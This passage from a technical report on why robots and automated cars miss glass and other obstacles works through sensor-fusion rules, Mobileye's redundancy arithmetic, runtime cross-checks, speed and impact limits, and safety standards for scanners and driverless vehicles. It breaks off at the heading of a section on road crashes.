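Ultrasonic sensors are cheap enough that price is unlikely to decide whether developers use them. The whole drone built by Velmurugan and colleagues costs about $400. Its ultrasonic sensing uses 1.2 milliwatts. They say this is 2,833 times less than the alternative, apparently the radar they tested, which would therefore use about 3.4 watts. They acknowledge that the saving hardly matters on their drone, which uses more than 100 watts in total when hovering. A few watts would probably matter little on a wheeled delivery robot either, so its developers could choose radar if it performed better on their glass.

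Software can use more power than the sensor it replaces. Saranga's neural network needs about 170 milliwatts at its normal rate, roughly 140 times as much as the ultrasonic sensing. *GlassGuard* ran on a laptop with a powerful graphics processor, which a small delivery robot may not have. TOPGN needs much less computing power and is the cheapest of these options for a robot that already has a suitable lidar. The lidar must scan at many heights, so TOPGN would not work with the single-plane lidars on many indoor robots.

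Maintenance is probably the larger cost. Someone has to keep the new sensors clean, check their alignment after knocks and repeat the glass tests after software updates. A dead ultrasonic sensor is also easy to overlook, because a working one also receives no echo in an open corridor. The robot can check for this during normal work by comparing its lidar and ultrasonic readings whenever it is stopped facing a plain wall. Both should give the same distance, and if they differ by more than a few centimetres, the robot can continue at a lower speed and alert a technician.

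## Combining sensors that disagree

At the glass wall, the office robot's new ultrasonic sensor reports an obstacle two metres ahead, while its lidar reports three metres of open corridor. The software has to resolve the conflict within a fraction of a second, using a rule the developers chose in advance. With a poor rule, the robot can hit the glass even though one of its sensors detected it.

### Three rules for stopping

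The robot can stop if any sensor reports an obstacle, stop only if all of them do, or follow a majority vote, which needs at least three sensors.

Suppose the lidar causes 0.1 false stops an hour and the ultrasonic sensor causes 2, mostly from door frames and stray echoes. If either sensor can stop the robot, the rates add up to as much as 2.1 an hour, or about 17 in an eight-hour day, compared with roughly one a day for the lidar alone. If both must agree, a false stop happens only when both are wrong at the same moment, which is about once in 9,000 hours if the errors are independent and last one second each.

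Missed detections change in the opposite direction. In the earlier invented example, the lidar misses 699 obstacles in 100,000, the ultrasonic sensor misses 5,000, and both miss the same 35. For the majority vote, add a radar that misses 5% of everything and causes one false stop an hour, and assume that the three sensors miss independently within each type of obstacle:

| Rule | Obstacles missed per 100,000 | False stops |
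|---|---|---|
| Lidar alone | 699 | 1 in 10 hours |
| Stop if lidar or ultrasonic reports an obstacle | 35 | up to 2.1 an hour |
| Stop only if lidar and ultrasonic agree | 5,664 | 1 in 9,000 hours |
| Majority of lidar, ultrasonic and radar | 316 | 1 in 800 hours |

Requiring agreement makes the robot miss eight times as many obstacles as it did with the lidar alone. Whether a majority vote is a good compromise depends on which sensors vote. If the third sensor is a depth camera that misses the same panes as the lidar, the two outvote the ultrasonic sensor. The robot then misses about 600 of the 1,000 glass obstacles, as many as with the lidar alone.

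*Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes BMW's approach, includes a worked example of a majority vote among sensors. A camera, a lidar and a radar each face 1,000 pedestrians and miss none, one and two respectively. If the sensors fail independently, the vote misses about 1.1 pedestrians in 100,000, after allowing for the small sample. Showing the same result by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 successful stops, so the calculation reduces the testing needed by a factor of 100. But if two of the sensors miss one pedestrian in 10,000 for a shared reason, the true miss rate would be about ten times higher, and there would be a 90% chance that no such pedestrian appeared among the 1,000.

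Some designs also let a channel withdraw its vote when it detects its own fault. *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles* evaluates a two-channel design of this kind alongside ordinary two-channel and majority designs. A lidar that misses clean glass would still vote, though, because it passes its own checks.

For glass, then, the office robot should stop if either sensor reports an obstacle, and its developers have to reduce the false stops another way.

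### Waiting for several readings

One way is to require five successive readings before the robot brakes. At ten readings a second this takes about 0.5 seconds, during which the robot travels 0.75 metres at 1.5 metres per second. It must then detect the glass from 2.3 metres away on a dry floor instead of 1.6. (Uber's engineers had built a one-second delay before braking into the car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, also to avoid false alarms.)

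Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how long the false readings last. Two false stops an hour, at 36,000 readings an hour, means that one reading in 18,000 is wrong. If those errors were independent, requiring two readings in a row would cut false stops to about one in a year of non-stop driving, with a wait of only 0.2 seconds. But a door frame can stay in the sensor's cone for a second or more and produce ten false readings in a row, so even requiring five would not prevent the false stop. Developers should record the false stops and check how long each one lasts before choosing how many readings to require.

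Requiring an unbroken run of detections is also strict. If the ultrasonic sensor detects a slanted pane in 80% of readings, independently each time, the chance that it detects the pane in all of any given five readings is 33%. Accepting four detections out of five raises this chance to 74% with no extra delay.

### Early and late fusion

The voting rules above are a form of late fusion, in which each sensor has its own detection software and the results are then combined. Early fusion combines the raw readings before detecting objects. For example, software can attach lidar distances to the pixels of a camera image, and a single neural network then detects objects in the combined data.

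Early fusion can detect an object even when the evidence from each sensor is too weak on its own. Suppose three sensors each indicate an 80% chance that a dim shape is a person, and the robot stops only if the chance is above 95%. No sensor reaches that threshold, so the robot drives on under all three voting rules. But if the shape was equally likely beforehand to be a person or not, and the three pieces of evidence are independent, together they give odds of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1 that it is a person, or a chance of more than 98%.

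This is the best argument for joint fusion, but one bad alignment or software fault can affect everything, and a learned network may rely mostly on one of its sensors. Liang, Xie and colleagues addressed this reliance in *BEVFusion* (2022). They pointed out that leading camera-lidar detectors of the time used lidar points to decide which parts of the image to examine, so they could miss an object if the lidar returned nothing from it, however clear the image was.

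Training can encourage this dependence. If the lidar alone is enough for 99% of the training examples, the network gains little by learning to use another sensor for the remaining 1%, which may be the examples with glass. Developers can blank out the lidar data in some examples to force the network to use the other sensors, but this simulates a lidar that returns no data. A lidar facing a glass pane returns plausible distances to the wall behind it, so the network also needs training examples with real glass.

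### How a map can erase a correct reading

Many robots combine their sensors in a single occupancy grid, where every sensor updates the same cells. Even if the ultrasonic sensor detects a glass pane correctly every time, the grid can still show those cells as free, because lidar readings taken through the glass can outweigh the ultrasonic ones.

Suppose the cell containing the pane starts at even odds of being occupied. Each ultrasonic echo multiplies those odds by 4, and each lidar beam that passes through multiplies them by 0.7. If the cell is five centimetres wide and the beams are one centimetre apart, five beams cross it in every scan and together multiply the odds by 0.17. One echo and one scan therefore multiply the odds by 0.67. After one second, with ten correct echoes and ten scans, the map gives the cell a 2% chance of being occupied, and the planner treats it as free floor.

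The calculation is wrong because it treats the 50 beams as independent evidence, although all of them passed through for the same reason. In practice the echo may count for even less than in this example, because at two metres a 57° cone covers an arc about 40 cells long, and the echo could have come from any of them.

A safer design keeps a separate layer for each sensor and treats a cell as occupied if either layer marks it as occupied. Lidar beams can then clear only the obstacles that the lidar put on the map. But a stray ultrasonic echo stays on the map until the ultrasonic sensor measures past that spot or the mark expires. If marks expire too slowly, the robot may get stuck in an empty corridor.

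*The Safety Shell* (2023) compares how several designs for automated cars behave when their channels disagree. One design uses conservative free-space fusion, which estimates cautiously where the road is clear. When the main channel missed an object or put it in the wrong place, this design could continue the journey, while a basic design that switched to its fallback could not. The fusion did not help when the main channel's planner chose an unsafe path, and the car then had to switch to its fallback planner and stop.

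### Mobileye's case for separate channels

Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, has made the best-known case for keeping sensors apart. Its argument began with *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which sets a target of one dangerous sensing error in a billion hours. Testing this directly would mean recording 3.3 million cars for a year. The paper instead proposes three subsystems based on different technologies, with a majority vote. If each subsystem has at most a probability p of a dangerous miss, and the same for a dangerous false detection, then:

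P(the vote is wrong) ≤ 6cp²

The 6 is the three possible pairs of subsystems multiplied by the two types of error. The factor c limits how much more often two subsystems err together than they would if their errors were independent, so c is 1 for independent errors. With c at 1, each subsystem can make at most one error of each type in about 77,000 hours to meet the target. This is why the paper estimates that testing would take on the order of 100,000 hours.

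By 2020 Mobileye had moved to two channels, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar. Each channel builds its own picture of the surroundings, and the company ran two test fleets to check that each could drive alone. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) objects that ordinary fusion produces a single picture that depends on all the sensors. Separate channels make each channel's mistakes visible in testing, whereas in a fused system one sensor can hide another's weakness. Mobileye could also sell the camera channel separately as a driver-assistance system.

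Writing for Intel, Mobileye's parent company, Weast (2020) estimated the failure rate of the two-channel design in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*. If each channel fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, multiplying the two failure rates gives one joint failure in 100 million hours. Weast calls this 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but by Weast's own figure of one injury accident in 50,000 hours for human drivers, it would be 2,000 times safer.

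The multiplication also counts two failures as coinciding if they occur anywhere within the same hour. Real sensing failures may last only a second, so independent ones would overlap far less often than Weast calculates, which makes the estimate conservative on this point.

### Testing the multiplication

Shared causes matter much more. Suppose a certain share of each channel's failures affects both channels at once, and the rest are independent:

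| Share of failures that affect both channels | Average time between joint failures |
|---|---|
| None | 100 million hours |
| 0.1% | about 9 million hours |
| 1% | about 1 million hours |
| 10% | about 100,000 hours |

Weast's target for the whole car is 10 million hours, which the car would narrowly miss even with a share of 0.1%. With a share of 10%, the top of the IEC 61508 checklist's range for sensors, the car would be only about twice as good as Weast's figure for a human driver. That is still ten times as good as either channel alone, which is a good reason to have two channels, but it is far less than the claimed benefit.

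Road testing could not quickly show that the share is small enough, as was also true of the three-sensor system that Berk and colleagues studied. Showing that the share is below 0.1% would take about 30 million hours of testing, which is as long as it would take to test the whole car directly against the 10-million-hour target.

Mobileye's 2017 paper accepts that fog affects both cameras and lidar but argues that they fail in opposite ways, since the camera misses objects while the lidar reports objects that aren't there. This is plausible for fog, but both sensors miss clean glass, and in a majority vote they would outvote a radar that detected the pane. This matters more for an office robot than for a car, which rarely encounters a glass wall across the road. The glass example shows that the argument has to be checked separately for each triggering condition.

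Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, tested the independence assumption on neural networks. They first estimated that showing directly that an automated car's perception is safer than a human driver would require at least 1.5 trillion labelled images, costing at least 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's annual economic output. Redundancy is attractive because it might make collecting that much data unnecessary.

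They then trained networks to classify small pictures, varying the training data, the architecture and the starting values. Even the most diverse networks had errors with a correlation of about 0.6. If two such networks are each wrong 1% of the time, both are wrong together 0.6% of the time, 60 times as often as if their errors were independent. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. To imitate different sensors, they also gave each network a different two-dimensional view of a three-dimensional digit. This reduced the correlation more efficiently, but not enough to achieve the hoped-for saving in test data.

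The experiment is good evidence against assuming independence, but it does not show how dependent Mobileye's channels are. A camera and a radar respond to different physical signals, so views of a digit are a poor substitute for them.

Mobileye still describes the probability of missing a critical object as the product of the two subsystems' probabilities of missing it. In March 2026 the certification body TÜV SÜD formally recommended the company's safety management system for driverless cars, according to Mobileye (2026). Such a system governs how a company organises its safety work, so the recommendation does not show how often both subsystems miss the same object.

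A system can also use both joint and separate fusion. BMW's system for hands-off driving in motorway traffic jams has a channel that fuses all the sensors as well as separate sensor channels. The office robot could do something similar on a smaller scale by planning its route on a fused map and letting a short ultrasonic echo stop the motors directly.

### Deciding which channel to follow

Two channels can't form a majority, and braking whenever either one triggers it brings back the false stops. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* (2025) reports that Mobileye rejects this rule for three sensors because it triples unnecessary braking. The tripling depends on all three sensors erring equally often, but adding the ultrasonic sensor to the office robot multiplies false stops by 21.

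A vote can also fail when there are more than two options, because one channel might steer left, another right, and a third straight on. In 2024, Mobileye presented a scheme for such cases called Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The primary system proposes a path and the guardian checks whether it is safe. If the guardian rejects the path, the car follows the fallback system's path. For a yes-or-no choice such as braking, this gives the same result as a majority vote. If the camera (primary) and the radar (guardian) agree, the car follows them, and otherwise it follows the lidar (fallback).

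The scheme fails only if at least two of the three systems are wrong, but clean glass can easily cause this. Suppose the office robot used its camera as primary, the ultrasonic sensor as guardian and the lidar as fallback. The camera system plans a path through the pane, the guardian correctly rejects it, and control passes to the lidar system, which also plans a path through the pane. A slow robot can avoid the problem by stopping whenever the guardian rejects a path. A car at motorway speed can stop less freely, because stopping in a traffic lane is itself dangerous.

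Mobileye's newer safety method gives redundancy a more limited role than the 2017 paper did. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) argue that a low average failure rate is necessary but not sufficient, and that developers must also eliminate unreasonable risks. According to Driving Vision News, the method treats errors that engineers can reproduce on a test track under ISO 21448 and uses redundancy for rare errors that they cannot predict or reproduce. Under this division, a lidar's failure to detect clean glass belongs in the first group, so developers should fix it directly rather than rely on voting among sensors.

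*Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) proposes a design called Daruma, which compares the channels' planned paths as well as their object lists. Two channels may plan to pass an obstacle on different sides, and if both plans are safe, the car has no reason to stop. Daruma checks each plan against what the other channels detect, gives each channel a safety score and switches to a safer one when necessary. This avoids many unnecessary stops. But if no channel detects the glass, a plan that goes through it still gets a good score.

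### Checking one sensor against another

Sensors can also check each other while the robot is running. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes an early monitor that compares the objects found by a camera with those found by a lidar. The monitor first calculates a safety zone around the vehicle from its speed and steering angle, and ignores everything outside. Within the zone, it pairs camera and lidar objects whose class, distance, width and height are similar enough. If an object remains unpaired past a time limit, the monitor reports an inconsistency.

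The monitor was tested on a stationary one-eighth-scale model car in three scenes. When only the lidar detected a wooden dummy inside the zone, the monitor reported an inconsistency. It correctly raised no alarm when the dummy was outside the zone, or when both sensors detected a traffic light inside it. These tests show that the logic works, but three motionless scenes are not enough to estimate the rate of missed or false alarms.

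The monitor also reports no problem when both lists are empty. This is unavoidable, since most empty lists come from empty roads, but it means that a pane missed by both sensors raises no alarm. The two lists were also not fully separate in the experiment. The detection networks gave no distances, so Aslam and colleagues calculated them from the lidar's points. An error in those points could therefore affect both lists, and the lists might still agree.

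A mismatch does not show which sensor is right, and Aslam and colleagues left the vehicle's reaction to later work. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) extends this approach with a voter that chooses among several AI-based perception paths and a simpler fallback path without AI. The fallback should not share mistakes that the networks learned from their training data, although it can still rely on the same sensors.

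*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a safety layer that can override a car's learned system. The layer is a lidar-based obstacle detector simple enough for engineers to verify. It uses lane information from the learned system to judge which obstacles matter, which makes the car less over-cautious but slightly raises the risk when all of the learned system's inputs fail together. A verified lidar detector would be a poor fallback for the office robot, because verifying the software does not help when too little light returns from the glass.

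### Sensors that only partly overlap

Votes and cross-checks work best when every sensor could have detected the obstacle, but often some could not. Neither radar nor lidar can detect the colour of a traffic light, so Mobileye's second channel cannot back up the cameras for that task. Cassel, Bergenhem and colleagues call this incomplete redundancy in *On Perception Safety Requirements and Multi Sensor Systems for Automated Driving Systems* (2020). They propose making each sensor responsible for a defined part of the information, and adapting those responsibilities to the conditions, since rain or darkness changes what a sensor can do.

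Applied to the office robot, with an ultrasonic range of five metres, this might give:

| Obstacle | Lidar | Ultrasonic ring | Channels to rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardboard box, 2 m ahead | Detects | Detects | Two |
| Cardboard box, 8 m ahead | Detects | Out of range | Lidar only |
| Person in a thick coat, 2 m ahead | Detects | May miss | Lidar only |
| Clean slanted pane, 2 m ahead | May miss | Detects | Ultrasonic only |
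| Thin chain, 2 m ahead | May miss | May miss | None |

The table shows how to interpret a sensor that reports nothing. If the ultrasonic ring reports nothing, that is some evidence against a box two metres away, but not against one eight metres away.

It also shows where developers may multiply miss rates. They can do so for the nearby box if tests support the independence of the sensors' misses, but at the slanted pane the ultrasonic ring has to meet the safety limit by itself. The robot's limit was one miss in 730,000 glass panels. If one panel in 200 is difficult and the lidar misses all of those, the ring may miss at most one difficult panel in 3,650, even if the robot never misses any other glass. To show this with 95% confidence, developers would need about 11,000 encounters with difficult panels without a miss.

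## Speed limits, restricted areas and safety-rated sensors

Few developers of an office robot will stage 11,000 test encounters with glass panes that are hard to detect. The alternative is to arrange the building and the robot's movements so that failing to detect a pane does little harm. The options are to mark the glass, keep the robot away from it, slow the robot down or soften the collision, and most of these cost less than a new sensor.

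### Marking the glass and closing it off

Matte tape on glass scatters laser light much as plaster does, so a lidar can detect the tape at angles where it would miss bare glass. Adept Technology's *Adept Pioneer LX Platform User's Guide* (2013) recommends tape or painted strips on any glass the robot must drive close to. The Pioneer LX is a general-purpose indoor robot whose laser scans a single horizontal plane about 19 centimetres above the floor. The strip has to cross that plane, so the stickers that offices put at eye level for people are more than a metre too high.

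The strip also needs to be tall enough for the beam to hit it when the robot tilts. A 1° tilt on an uneven floor moves the beam up or down by about 3 centimetres at 1.6 metres and 9 centimetres at five metres. Omron's *LD Platform OEM User's Guide* (2018), which covers a later robot with the same weakness, recommends barriers 25 centimetres tall at stairs and loading docks. The robot can detect a 20-centimetre barrier, but the extra height allows for uneven floors.

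Marking glass panes is usually the best first choice where the robot's operator controls the building. The markings let the robot detect a pane like any other obstacle, even if it loses track of its own position. But tape peels off, cleaners remove it, and the maker of a sidewalk robot cannot put strips on every bus shelter in a city.

Adding a no-go zone to the robot's map doesn't require permission from the owner of the glass. Omron's *Mobile Robot Software Suite User's Guide* covers "forbidden" and "resisted" areas. A resisted area presumably makes the robot less likely to choose a route without ruling it out. A forbidden area suits a pane across the end of a corridor, while a resisted area might suit a glass-lined corridor that the robot occasionally has to use.

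Adept and Omron both recommend using zones and markings together. For unsafe areas in general, Omron wants physical barriers, with map zones only as an addition. One good reason is that the robot's estimate of its own position can be wrong. In one of Negri's warehouse scenarios, someone moves a stack of pallets and the estimate drifts by more than 20 centimetres without triggering a correction. Negri proposes requiring the error to stay below 20 centimetres 99% of the time. Even then, the error could exceed a zone's 20-centimetre margin for almost five minutes of an eight-hour day.

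Glass probably makes this worse, because the robot finds its position by matching laser readings to mapped surfaces, and a corridor with glass on both sides has few surfaces the laser can detect. The several feet of padding that Omron advises at drop-offs would be a safer margin.

### Lower speed

The energy of a moving robot is

E = ½mv²

where m is its mass and v its speed. A Pioneer LX weighs 60 kilograms, carries up to 60 more and has a top speed of 1.8 metres per second. Fully loaded at top speed it has 194 joules, about as much as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from two metres. Halving the payload removes a quarter of that energy, while halving the speed removes three quarters.

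The table combines this mass with the braking assumed earlier for the office robot, a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared:

| Speed | Collision energy, 120 kg | Distance at which the robot must detect the glass | Distance travelled while braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 m/s | 194 J | 216 cm | 162 cm |
| 1.5 m/s | 135 J | 158 cm | 113 cm |
| 0.9 m/s | 49 J | 68 cm | 41 cm |
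| 0.5 m/s | 15 J | 28 cm | 13 cm |
| 0.3 m/s | 5 J | 14 cm | 5 cm |

At 0.5 metres per second, the robot can stop in time after a detection that would have come too late at full speed. Slowing down does not help the lidar detect a glass pane at a bad angle. If the robot never detects the glass, it still hits it, but with a ninth of the kinetic energy it would have had at 1.5 metres per second.

A robot takes 6.7 seconds longer to cover five metres at 0.5 metres per second than at 1.5, so slowing down at all 200 panels would add 22 minutes a day. It makes more sense to slow down only where glass lies across the route.

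Negri proposes a speed limit of 1 metre per second within two metres of a person and 0.5 metres per second within one metre, but the robot can apply these limits only after it has detected the person. A slow zone around mapped glass, like Serve's near bus shelters, applies even if the robot does not detect the glass.

On Omron's robot, the emergency stop triggered by the safety scanner is inactive below 0.3 metres per second. Omron states that the robot still checks for obstacles and avoids them at these speeds, but this presumably relies on the ordinary navigation software. A developer who set a limit of 0.25 metres per second near glass could therefore remove the certified stop for anyone standing there, so 0.35 might be the better choice.

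The slow zone also relies on ordinary software. An independent safety system on the robot enforces speed limits that software settings cannot change, but its forward limit on the LD-60 is about 2.1 metres per second, which is far too high to help near a glass pane.

### Bumpers and impact limits

Adept describes the front bumper of the Pioneer LX as the fallback for obstacles that the other sensors miss. A bumper can detect glass, but only on contact, so the robot must stop before the bumper compresses far enough for the rigid body behind it to hit the pane. If the bumper can compress by 10 centimetres and braking starts after 0.05 seconds, the robot can stop in that distance from about 0.4 metres per second. From 1.5 metres per second, it needs more than a metre to stop.

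A low front bumper does not protect a tall load that sticks out above it. Omron provides a connector for extra bumpers on the load, but warns that the connector is not safety-rated.

For people, the nearest thing to a published impact limit comes from ISO/TS 15066 (2016), a specification for robot arms that share a workspace with humans. Its limits rest on the onset of pain, which makes them stricter than injury limits. For a brief impact on the shin it allows 260 newtons, and it models the lower leg as a spring with a stiffness of 60 newtons per millimetre in front of a 75-kilogram body. The highest permissible speed is then

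v = F / √(μk)

where F is the force limit, k the stiffness of the contact, and μ the combined effective mass, m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂). For the 120-kilogram robot, μ is 46 kilograms and the limit is 0.16 metres per second, slower than most people would tolerate from a delivery robot. A soft bumper that compresses by 5 centimetres at 260 newtons raises it to 0.55. The calculation leaves out a fall after the impact, or a person trapped against a wall, either of which could be worse than the blow.

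The European standard EN 12600 classifies glass by how it behaves under impact. Testers swing a 50-kilogram weight with rubber tyres into a pane from heights of up to 1.2 metres. The highest drop gives 589 joules, about three times the energy of the loaded Pioneer LX at top speed. Passing the test doesn't show that a pane would survive a collision with the robot, because a pane can pass by breaking safely, and because the tyres spread the load, whereas the metal corner of a robot concentrates it. In an office, it is better to choose a speed at which the bumper can absorb the impact than to rely on the glass surviving it.

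### Limits handed to the user

Adept's guide twice lists glass doors and walls among the hazards operators must take care to avoid, along with loose cables and pits without railings. Its later description of the laser explains that the laser cannot reliably detect glass, mirrors and other highly reflective objects. Only that description includes the advice about tape and forbidden zones, so an operator who reads just the first list learns that glass is a problem but not what to do about it.

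Omron's later guide is arguably more confusing. Its safety chapter gives a rule of thumb that a place is safe for the robot if a wheelchair can get around it safely and easily. Many wheelchair-accessible offices have glass walls, but the specific warning about glass comes 81 pages later, in the description of the sensors.

In *Safety and Verification for a Mobile Guide Robot*, Aitken, McAree and colleagues (2015) began a safety case for a Pioneer LX at the University of Sheffield that would lead visitors around a building. They copied Adept's list of things to avoid, including glass doors and walls, stated that the building satisfied every item, and concluded that no further mitigation was necessary. They may well have been right about the building at the time, but the paper includes no survey to support this and no plan to repeat the check after building work.

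Aitken and colleagues were more careful about limits that people might break. Adept also forbids riding on the robot or loading it with more than 60 kilograms. Aitken and colleagues expected that somebody would try, so they proposed a load sensor on top to keep the robot from moving if that happened. The glass limit is weaker because it has no such sensor to enforce it.

Some evidence suggests that users neglect this kind of instruction. *Using laser scanners* (2015), from the German statutory accident insurers (DGUV), looks at how companies set up scanners on transport vehicles. Scanner makers specify an extra safety distance to allow for measurement error, but the report found that users often ignored it or poorly understood how scanners work. It gives no percentages, and adding a distance to a detection zone is a different task from looking for glass. Still, an office manager with a new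 delivery robot is unlikely to do better than these industrial users of protective equipment.

European machinery law requires manufacturers to reduce a risk first through the design, then add protective devices, and only then warn users about what remains. A warning about glass is therefore acceptable as a supplement but weak as the main defence. Developers can strengthen the warning by making it a step that someone has to complete. For example, they could program the robot not to start work on a new floor until the installer has walked each route and confirmed the position of every pane.

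### Recognising the edge of the operating domain

Even if the developers exclude unmarked glass from the operating domain, the robot may still encounter some. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to show that the robot recognises when it is leaving its domain and then follows a strategy that keeps the risk low. The evidence must cover approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside and re-entering. In each situation, the robot might recognise the boundary too late, miss it altogether or reverse its decision too quickly.

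The requirement is nearly circular for glass. The robot leaves its domain when it heads for an unmarked pane, but it would have to detect the pane to know this, and a robot that could do that reliably would not need the restriction.

Fog is easier to detect than a clean slanted pane, because a laser scanner can measure the fog but gets only a normal reading of the wall behind the pane. According to Vision Systems Design's *Safety laser scanner from SICK designed for outdoor applications*, the outdoorScan3 scanner detects fog and triggers a safe stop when visibility falls below 50 metres. Negri's proposal that a robot slow to 0.5 metres per second when its sensor data look unfamiliar would probably not help with the pane, because a normal reading of the wall would look familiar.

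Where a robot cannot directly measure the boundary of its operating domain, Hawkins and colleagues allow a proxy. In their example, a car's domain ends at a certain intensity of rain, and the car relies on the sensor that switches its wipers to rapid. The wipers switch in lighter rain than the limit, so the car detects the boundary too early rather than too late.

For glass, the robot's position and the date would make a reasonable proxy. The developers could limit the domain to parts of the building surveyed within the past three months, with every pane marked or mapped. The robot can check both conditions without detecting any glass. These checks would miss partitions installed since the last survey. The robot could detect some of these from posts or door handles that are missing from the map, or from an ultrasonic echo where the lidar shows open floor.

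Hawkins and colleagues also warn about "flip-flopping", when a system switches rapidly between classifying itself as inside and outside its domain. A pane that is detected in one scan but not the next could cause this. They suggest treating the robot as outside its domain for a minimum period after each such detection, even if the evidence disappears.

Once the robot has recognised the problem, it should stop before asking a person for help, because handing over control is slow. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over. The office robot would travel more than 50 metres in that time.

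Stopping also carries some risk. Because the Pioneer LX is only about 45 centimetres tall, Aitken and colleagues identified it as a trip hazard when stationary, especially in front of a door or in a crowded lift. They proposed an audible warning and a retreat to a parking place chosen in advance. Near suspected glass, the safest retreat is probably back along the path the robot has just driven.

### What a safety rating covers

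A safety-rated laser scanner does not necessarily solve the problem, even though its purpose is to protect people from machines. The scanner on the Pioneer LX is rated at performance level d, but the guide that lists this rating also warns about glass.

The safety rating has two parts. IEC 61496-3, the standard for scanners that detect people by diffusely reflected light, covers what the scanner can detect, and ISO 13849-1, revised in 2023, covers how rarely the safety function fails.

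To test detection, testers place cylinders in the scanner's protective field, the area in which an object must trigger a stop. Each cylinder is as wide as the smallest object the scanner is specified to detect, for instance 70 millimetres for a leg. A black cylinder, which reflects only about 1.8% of the light, represents very dark clothing or shoes. Testers use a white cylinder and a retroreflective one, which sends light straight back like a safety vest, to check that bright surfaces do not disrupt the measurement. They also vary conditions such as the background, stray light and temperature.

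A scanner can detect the standard's darkest test target, a black cylinder that reflects 1.8% of the light, and still miss a slanted pane of clean glass, which reflects about 8%. The cylinder scatters light in all directions, so some always returns to the scanner, but the pane reflects it away.

Performance levels, from a to e, rate how unlikely a safety function is to fail dangerously. At level d, the average probability of a dangerous failure must be below one in a million per hour. For a robot working eight hours a day, that means less than one dangerous failure in 300 years on average. Engineers derive the level from the lifetimes of the parts, the arrangement of the channels, the share of faults that self-tests catch, and precautions against common-cause failures.

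If a scanner missed one difficult pane of glass a day, its misses would be 125,000 times as frequent as the dangerous failures that ceiling allows. They would not count towards the ceiling, because every part of the scanner would be working.

Manufacturers disclose the limits of their safety-rated scanners. SICK's *nanoScan3 Pro I/O* (2024), the manual for a level d scanner used on automated vehicles, contains the sentence "Transparent objects are not detected" in its section on inappropriate use. SICK also rules out outdoor use and instructs machine builders to keep mirrors, highly reflective objects and smoke out of the protective field. This safety-rated field extends to at most three metres. The scanner's warning field reaches ten metres, but SICK prohibits using it for safety.

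The protective field can still help at a glass wall by chance, because it reacts to whatever is behind the pane. If a solid wall stands half a metre behind the glass and the field reaches 1.6 metres ahead, the wall enters the field when the robot is 1.1 metres from the pane. The robot then brakes too late to stop, but hits the glass at about 1 metre per second instead of 1.5. With the field extended to three metres, the robot would stop in time for any wall up to 1.4 metres behind the glass. However, it would also stop for many objects that were not in its way, and it would still fail to stop in time if there were an open meeting room behind the pane.

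A safety-rated scanner is still worth having on the office robot because it gives good protection against the most serious accident, running into a person, without relying on the navigation software. However, the safety case should not present it as a solution to the problem of detecting glass.

### Rules for driverless vehicles

ISO 3691-4 (second edition, 2023) covers driverless industrial trucks such as warehouse carriers. It requires them to detect people in their path and stop, normally with a safety function at performance level d. Testers check this with opaque cylinders that represent a person lying down and an upright leg. The standard also specifies clearance between the truck's route and fixed objects, so that nobody gets trapped, and lower speeds and marked zones where there is too little room. Omron's guide still refers to EN 1525, the European standard that ISO 3691-4 replaced,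 and to its speed limit of 0.3 metres per second in any direction that the detection devices do not cover.

That last rule is a useful model for handling glass. If no sensor on the office robot can detect a certain pane, the robot is in effect driving in an uncovered direction, and limiting it to the same speed would be consistent. ISO 3691-4 does not require this. It also does not cover the additional hazards of trucks in public areas, so it suits a warehouse much better than an office with visitors.

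IEC TS 62998-1 (2019) applies to sensors that protect people but fall outside the older product standards because they use a new technology, work outdoors or combine several sensors. It has manufacturers specify which objects the sensor must detect, under which surrounding conditions and how dependably, instead of relying on one fixed set of test pieces. SICK's outdoor scanner meets the specification, according to Vision Systems Design. Manufacturers can also use it to make a safety claim for a lidar and an ultrasonic ring working together, which IEC 61496-3 gives them no way to do. But a sensor can meet the specification and still miss transparent objects if the manufacturer didn't list them.

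The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the 2006 directive under which SICK declared its scanner's conformity. It adds explicit rules for autonomous mobile machinery. Such a machine must work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, or carry devices intended to detect people, domestic animals and any other obstacle that could endanger them or the machine's safe operation. Manufacturers may do both. Where relevant, a human supervisor must be able to receive information from the machine and stop it remotely.

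The Regulation also requires an independent body to assess certain safety functions that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether that phrase covers a detection network that no longer changes after training. A manufacturer that relied on such a network to detect glass would need to settle that question before selling the robot.

The wording on obstacles matters more for the translucent wall. Standards focused on detecting people let manufacturers treat glass as outside their responsibility, but a glass wall that could shatter over a passer-by is clearly an obstacle that endangers people. Manufacturers can still restrict where a robot works, but they will find it harder to argue that a line in the user's guide meets their responsibility.

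## Crashes, recalls and the camera-only dispute in road vehicles

The public knows far more about obstacles road vehicles miss than about glass walls office robots miss. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious crashes and recommends changes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety, investigates possible defects and can order recalls. A recall of driverless taxis usually means the company updates the software in its own fleet.

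NTSB investigators examine a vehicle's data themselves, whereas manufacturers write their own recall reports. In four of the recall reports described below, the manufacturer left the cause of the defect blank or marked it "not reported".

### Williston: a truck crossing the road

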